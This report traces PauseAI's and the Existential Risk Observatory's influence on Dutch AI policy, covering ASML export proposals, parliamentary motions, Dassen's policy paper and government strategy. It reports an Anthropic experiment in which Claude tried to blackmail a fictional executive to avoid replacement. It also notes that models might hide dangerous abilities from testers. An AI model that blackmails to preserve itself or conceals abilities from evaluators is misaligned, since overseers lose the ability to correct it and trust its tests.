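Searches found no reply to PauseAI's demand from ASML or the government. Similar ideas have since appeared in the press. In July 2026 Barten, the secretary of PauseAI's board, and Kritika Maheshwari proposed in the newspaper De Volkskrant that only organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely and democratically should be able to buy ASML's most advanced machines. Their main target was Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. AINauten's *From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders* summarises another opinion piece, which calls for an EU export ban to force a pause. AINauten objects that a ban would hurt European industry first and speed up chip programmes in China and the United States.

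Others want to use the same leverage to get more AI. In *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, Boekestijn (2026) proposes withholding ASML's machines from the United States until Europeans get access to the most advanced American models. The American government had cut off that access for nearly three weeks in June.

In *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, Van Gerven (2026) shares the worries of Barten and Maheshwari but argues that only international agreements can restrain AI. This is a strong objection to the Netherlands acting alone, but a weaker one to using ASML to enforce a treaty. ASML is the only company that sells the machines needed to make the best chips, so a country that wanted to cheat would struggle to equip a new factory for them without ASML.

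## Has it influenced the Dutch parliament and government?

No public record shows that PauseAI has changed a Dutch law, motion or government policy. Its only documented contact with a Dutch member of parliament is one public debate in Amsterdam. The Existential Risk Observatory, run by PauseAI board member Otto Barten, has had better access. It has had at least three members of parliament on its panels and has met others or their assistants, but there is no proof that it has changed policy either.

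### The debate in Amsterdam

The debate took place at Pakhuis de Zwijger, a debating centre, probably in the summer of 2023. Joep Meindertsma shared the panel with Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, who represented the liberal party D66 in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. Connor Leahy, head of the London AI safety company Conjecture, gave the opening talk by video link.

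Dekker-Abdulaziz sat on the digital affairs committee, so she was useful for Meindertsma to meet, but her interest in the subject didn't come from him. In its announcement, Pakhuis de Zwijger introduced her as the author of a recent motion for more AI safety research, which it said the Tweede Kamer had accepted unanimously.

A search for PauseAI's lobbying found no other meeting, email or hearing. There may have been some, since members of parliament can meet campaigners without announcing it. But in May 2026 PauseAI NL was still planning to teach its volunteers how to pitch their case, which suggests organised lobbying in The Hague had barely begun.

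In February 2025 the foreign affairs committee held a public briefing on AI diplomacy. The programme, the Tweede Kamer's *AI-diplomatie* (2025), lists an ambassador and four outside experts, none of them from PauseAI or the Observatory. The experts included Haroon Sheikh, a co-author of the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and Marleen Stikker, the director of Waag, who had dismissed the fear of AI leading a life of its own as nonsense.

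### The Observatory's own account

Barten co-founded the Observatory in 2021, two years before PauseAI began. The evening with Meindertsma was the Observatory's second debate at Pakhuis de Zwijger. The first, earlier in 2023, featured the AI researcher Stuart Russell by video link and filled all 320 seats. Two members of parliament joined the panel: Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD, then the largest governing party, and Lammert van Raan of the Party for the Animals. The evening cost less than €2,000 and took two senior team members about four weeks of full-time work each.

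The organisers wanted recognised experts to influence the politicians and deliberately invited no sceptics. Afterwards, the Existential Risk Observatory reported on the Effective Altruism Forum that both members had initiated a follow-up meeting, and that one had suggested discussing "what politics should do". It didn't expect them to write new policy, because for them this was "just one of fifty issues", but it hoped they would use its input when drafting questions and motions. This is an organiser's account of its own event, but the claim about the follow-up is specific and modest enough to believe.

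### A treaty with a condition

Barten's group also asks governments for something different, a conditional treaty under which countries would agree in advance to stop if tests showed that AI was too close to a serious danger, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon or escaping human control. In *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), a podcast interview, he described the treaty as a combination of two existing ideas. Several campaigners, including PauseAI, want countries to agree not to develop AI that could cause human extinction. Companies such as Anthropic have "responsible scaling policies", under which they test their own models and promise to hold back any that come too close to a serious danger.

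Barten argued that governments, rather than developers, should weigh safety against economic benefit. Developers own shares in their companies, he said, and focus almost entirely on making models more capable.

PauseAI would stop training of the most powerful models until someone shows that it is safe, whereas Barten would let it continue until someone finds that it is dangerous. Governments would find his version easier to sign because it would not have to stop any training immediately. But it depends heavily on tests, which could miss a dangerous ability that a model hides from testers or gains between tests.

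The two groups mostly use different methods. PauseAI recruits volunteers and protests, while the Observatory writes policy proposals and opinion pieces and brings politicians together with experts. Barten, a former Extinction Rebellion activist, called PauseAI's approach one of many that are "perfectly defendable intellectually". He also thought that it might provoke a backlash, and that quietly informing the right people might be what is needed.

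### Parliament before PauseAI

PauseAI cannot have prompted Dekker-Abdulaziz's motion on AI safety research, which she filed on 28 March 2023, eight weeks before the group's first protest. *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2023) asked the government to consider how it could encourage such research, for example through the research council NWO. Motions carry political weight but are not legally binding. She based hers on a warning from the WRR, the government's scientific council, that AI applications should be in line with society's values.

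The Observatory already existed, so it could have played a part in the motion. But it mentions the motion in its account of the first debate without claiming any credit, and the WRR is enough to explain the motion.

Parliament also debated AI that same day. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023), Dekker-Abdulaziz wanted an overall government vision on new products such as generative AI. She was worried about cheating in schools and about chatbots replacing office workers. Rajkowski asked the government to list the harm AI could do to Dutch society. She cited that morning's newspaper report about a young Belgian who had killed himself, allegedly after a chatbot persuaded him to. Nobody mentioned extinction, and Van Weerdenburg of the right-wing PVV warned against pretending that AI could already think for itself.

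Micky Adriaansens, the economic affairs minister, welcomed both requests. Rajkowski was therefore pressing the government on the dangers of AI before she sat on the Observatory's panel, which makes it harder to credit the Observatory with her later work.

### The 2024 motion on losing control

A year later, parliament came closer to PauseAI's concerns. On 22 April 2024, Six Dijkstra, Ceder and Rajkowski (2024), in *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s*, warned that people could lose control of advanced autonomous systems. They wanted the government to map how AI could threaten Dutch society and democracy. They also wanted an international AI strategy setting out the diplomacy needed to counter the development and use of "ontwrichtende" (disruptive) autonomous systems worldwide.

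Like PauseAI, they asked for international action against both the development and the use of dangerous systems. But they didn't mention a pause, a treaty or a limit on training. Their examples were automated cyber-sabotage, mass surveillance and large disinformation campaigns, all of which people could carry out with AI that remains fully under their control.

The amended version dates from 14 May 2024, the day after PauseAI's protests in thirteen countries. The timing is almost certainly a coincidence, because the members had asked for the strategy three weeks earlier and there is no record of a Dutch protest on 13 May.

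The Observatory has a better claim to have influenced the motion. Rajkowski signed it about a year after showing interest in a follow-up meeting, and it concerned the subject the Observatory had raised with her. But the other two signatories have no known link to the Observatory, and by then governments were openly discussing loss of control. In November 2023 the Netherlands had signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The Observatory may well have helped, though the motion could easily have come about without it.

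The vote count on the amended motion was not found, but the government acted on the motion. In December 2024 the two intelligence services and the national coordinator for counterterrorism published the threat analysis. They concluded that AI would probably strengthen nearly all existing threats to the Netherlands. The strategy did not follow until July 2026.

### Questions about OpenAI, and a vote on a different pause

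Rajkowski returned to the subject in June 2024, after the broadcaster NOS reported on an open letter in which current and former employees called OpenAI reckless. The letter listed the risks of growing inequality, disinformation, and a loss of control that could end in human extinction. She asked explicitly about inequality and disinformation but left out extinction (Rajkowski and Beljaarts, 2024, *Vragen van het lid Rajkowski (VVD) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken*). This suggests that the Observatory had not convinced her that extinction was the main danger, since her questions were an obvious place to raise it.

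She did ask what other dangers the minister saw, and what the government could do before the European AI Act fully applied. Dirk Beljaarts, the new economic affairs minister, answered that September. He relied mainly on the act, which requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risks" to test them, limit the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. He didn't mention loss of control or a pause either.

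In September 2025, the Tweede Kamer voted on whether to pause some AI rules, rather than AI development. Valize (2025), in *Motie van het lid Valize*, called for a temporary halt to the introduction of some obligations under the AI Act, as dozens of European technology companies and other organisations had requested. The motion failed, with the VVD, BBB, JA21, FVD and PVV in favour (*Stemming motie Formele Telecomraad d.d. 6 juni 2025*, 2025). Rajkowski's party, the VVD, had thus voted to delay part of the regulation that Beljaarts had offered her as the answer.

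News reports have continued to prompt questions. In February 2026, an MP for the Christian democratic CDA asked about the risks of autonomous AI assistants after reading an article that called one a "disaster waiting to happen" (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken*).

### Dassen's policy paper

The proposals closest to PauseAI's programme came from Laurens Dassen of the pro-European party Volt, who submitted a policy paper to the Tweede Kamer on 25 June 2026 (Dassen, 2026, *Geleidende brief*). Such a paper lets a member put proposals up for debate without writing a bill.

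The paper *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie* opens with an Anthropic experiment in which its model Claude tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Dassen calls this a loss-of-control scenario and asks what would happen if people tried to switch off a system that ran the electricity grid. He wants the Netherlands to form a coalition of medium-sized countries, which would later try to bring in the United States and China. His ideal outcome is a non-proliferation treaty like the one for nuclear weapons, with bans on the most dangerous kinds of AI and international supervision. At one point he says that governments should even hold back development when policy cannot keep up with research.

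Dassen also wants the government to start a research programme with ASML on checking how companies and states use AI chips. Registers would record who owns the chips, and sensors in data centres or security features in the chips could reveal large undeclared projects. Export rules could make such checks a condition of access. PauseAI had demonstrated for conditions on ASML's sales six months earlier, but it wanted ASML to sell only to customers that accept a moratorium on superintelligence, starting immediately.

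The timing would allow for influence, since PauseAI had also proposed a coalition of countries in April 2026 and PauseAI NL was discussing how to approach politicians in May. But Dassen doesn't name PauseAI or the Observatory anywhere in the paper or its 70 footnotes. He does cite The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, several times, along with Anthropic's research and an American senator's call for a moratorium on data centres. Treaties modelled on nuclear agreements and checks built into chips were common proposals well before 2026, so the similarity between his proposals and PauseAI's is weak evidence of influence.

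Dassen and PauseAI also have very different aims. Dassen wants Europe to compete with American AI as soon as possible, and estimates that building a European AI industry would cost €100 billion. PauseAI wants nobody to build the most powerful systems.

Dassen's own figures show little support for regulation. Of the 69 motions on AI that he counted up to May 2026, 40 were mainly about its opportunities and only eight asked the government to regulate it. Over the same period, members filed 916 motions on asylum.

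Dassen also made more modest requests, for an urgent European summit and an AI council of ministers, but the government was not persuaded. *Beantwoording vragen Volt over AI* (2026), an internal ministry note by the Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering, summarises the government's reply that more summits and councils are unnecessary because Dutch and European bodies already discuss AI regularly.

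### What the government wants instead

The government presented its vision on generative AI in January 2024, ten months after Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked for one. It wanted AI to be safe, fair, sustainable, and good for human wellbeing and autonomy. It named risks including disinformation, job losses, prejudice and dependence on foreign models. It also announced €204.5 million for an AI innovation programme and €13.5 million for a Dutch language model. Adriaansens said that Asia and the United States had taken the lead and that "Europe will have to catch up".

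The ministers responsible for foreign and economic affairs took much the same position on 12 December 2025, in a reply to the government's foreign policy advisers. The reply came the day before PauseAI's Amsterdam protest, so it could not have been a response to it. The Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken* (2025) promises stronger European AI and support for international rules. It mentions artificial general intelligence only as a goal in the race between the United States and China.

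The Netherlands has been willing to lead in restraining particular dangerous uses of AI. It started an international conference on military AI in 2023, proposed the first United Nations resolution on the subject, and chairs the UN group on autonomous weapons. This work sets rules for how armies use AI but doesn't limit how powerful AI may become.

On 3 July 2026 the government sent parliament the international AI strategy that the 2024 motion had requested. Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts (2026), in *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, wrote that public debate about AI was intensifying, and gave Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, rather than a protest, as their example. The motion had asked for diplomacy against disruptive autonomous systems, but the government's summary of the strategy lists prosperity and competitiveness first, then strategic autonomy, and last the development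 of AI in line with Dutch values, human rights and safety. Security Management's *Kabinet presenteert internationale AI-strategie* reports that the government also wanted better access to foreign markets for Dutch AI companies.

By then the government had a more immediate worry, because in June the United States had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models. D66 members Oualhadj and El Boujdaini (2026) asked in *Vragen van de leden Oualhadj en El Boujdaini* what the government would do about the country's dependence on American AI, and how the Netherlands could develop more technology that others depend on, as they do on ASML.

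The reply, Aerdts (2026), *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, is hard to reconcile with a pause. The government wanted secure access to the most advanced models for as long as Europe had none of its own. It had also told the European Commission that it was conditionally interested in joining a French and German initiative to build advanced AI systems that can compete with existing ones. If the Netherlands joined and the initiative succeeded, it would be helping to develop the kind of system whose training PauseAI wants to stop.

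The two sides agree that the largest models need special rules. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations, which is also one of the thresholds in PauseAI's proposal. But the act allows such training, whereas PauseAI would forbid it without an international agency's permission.

### The international summits

Members of the Dutch government attended the summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in Paris in February 2025. The most relevant commitment came in Seoul in May 2024, when the Netherlands joined a ministerial statement in which governments agreed to work on identifying the thresholds at which the risks of advanced AI would become severe. The statement resembles the first half of Barten's conditional treaty, but does not include a promise to stop when a model crosses a threshold. Barten's organisation presented its treaty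 in Time that November, so the treaty cannot have inspired the statement.

At the Paris summit, the Netherlands signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that dealt much less with extreme risks. In December 2025, the government was still considering whether to attend the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026.
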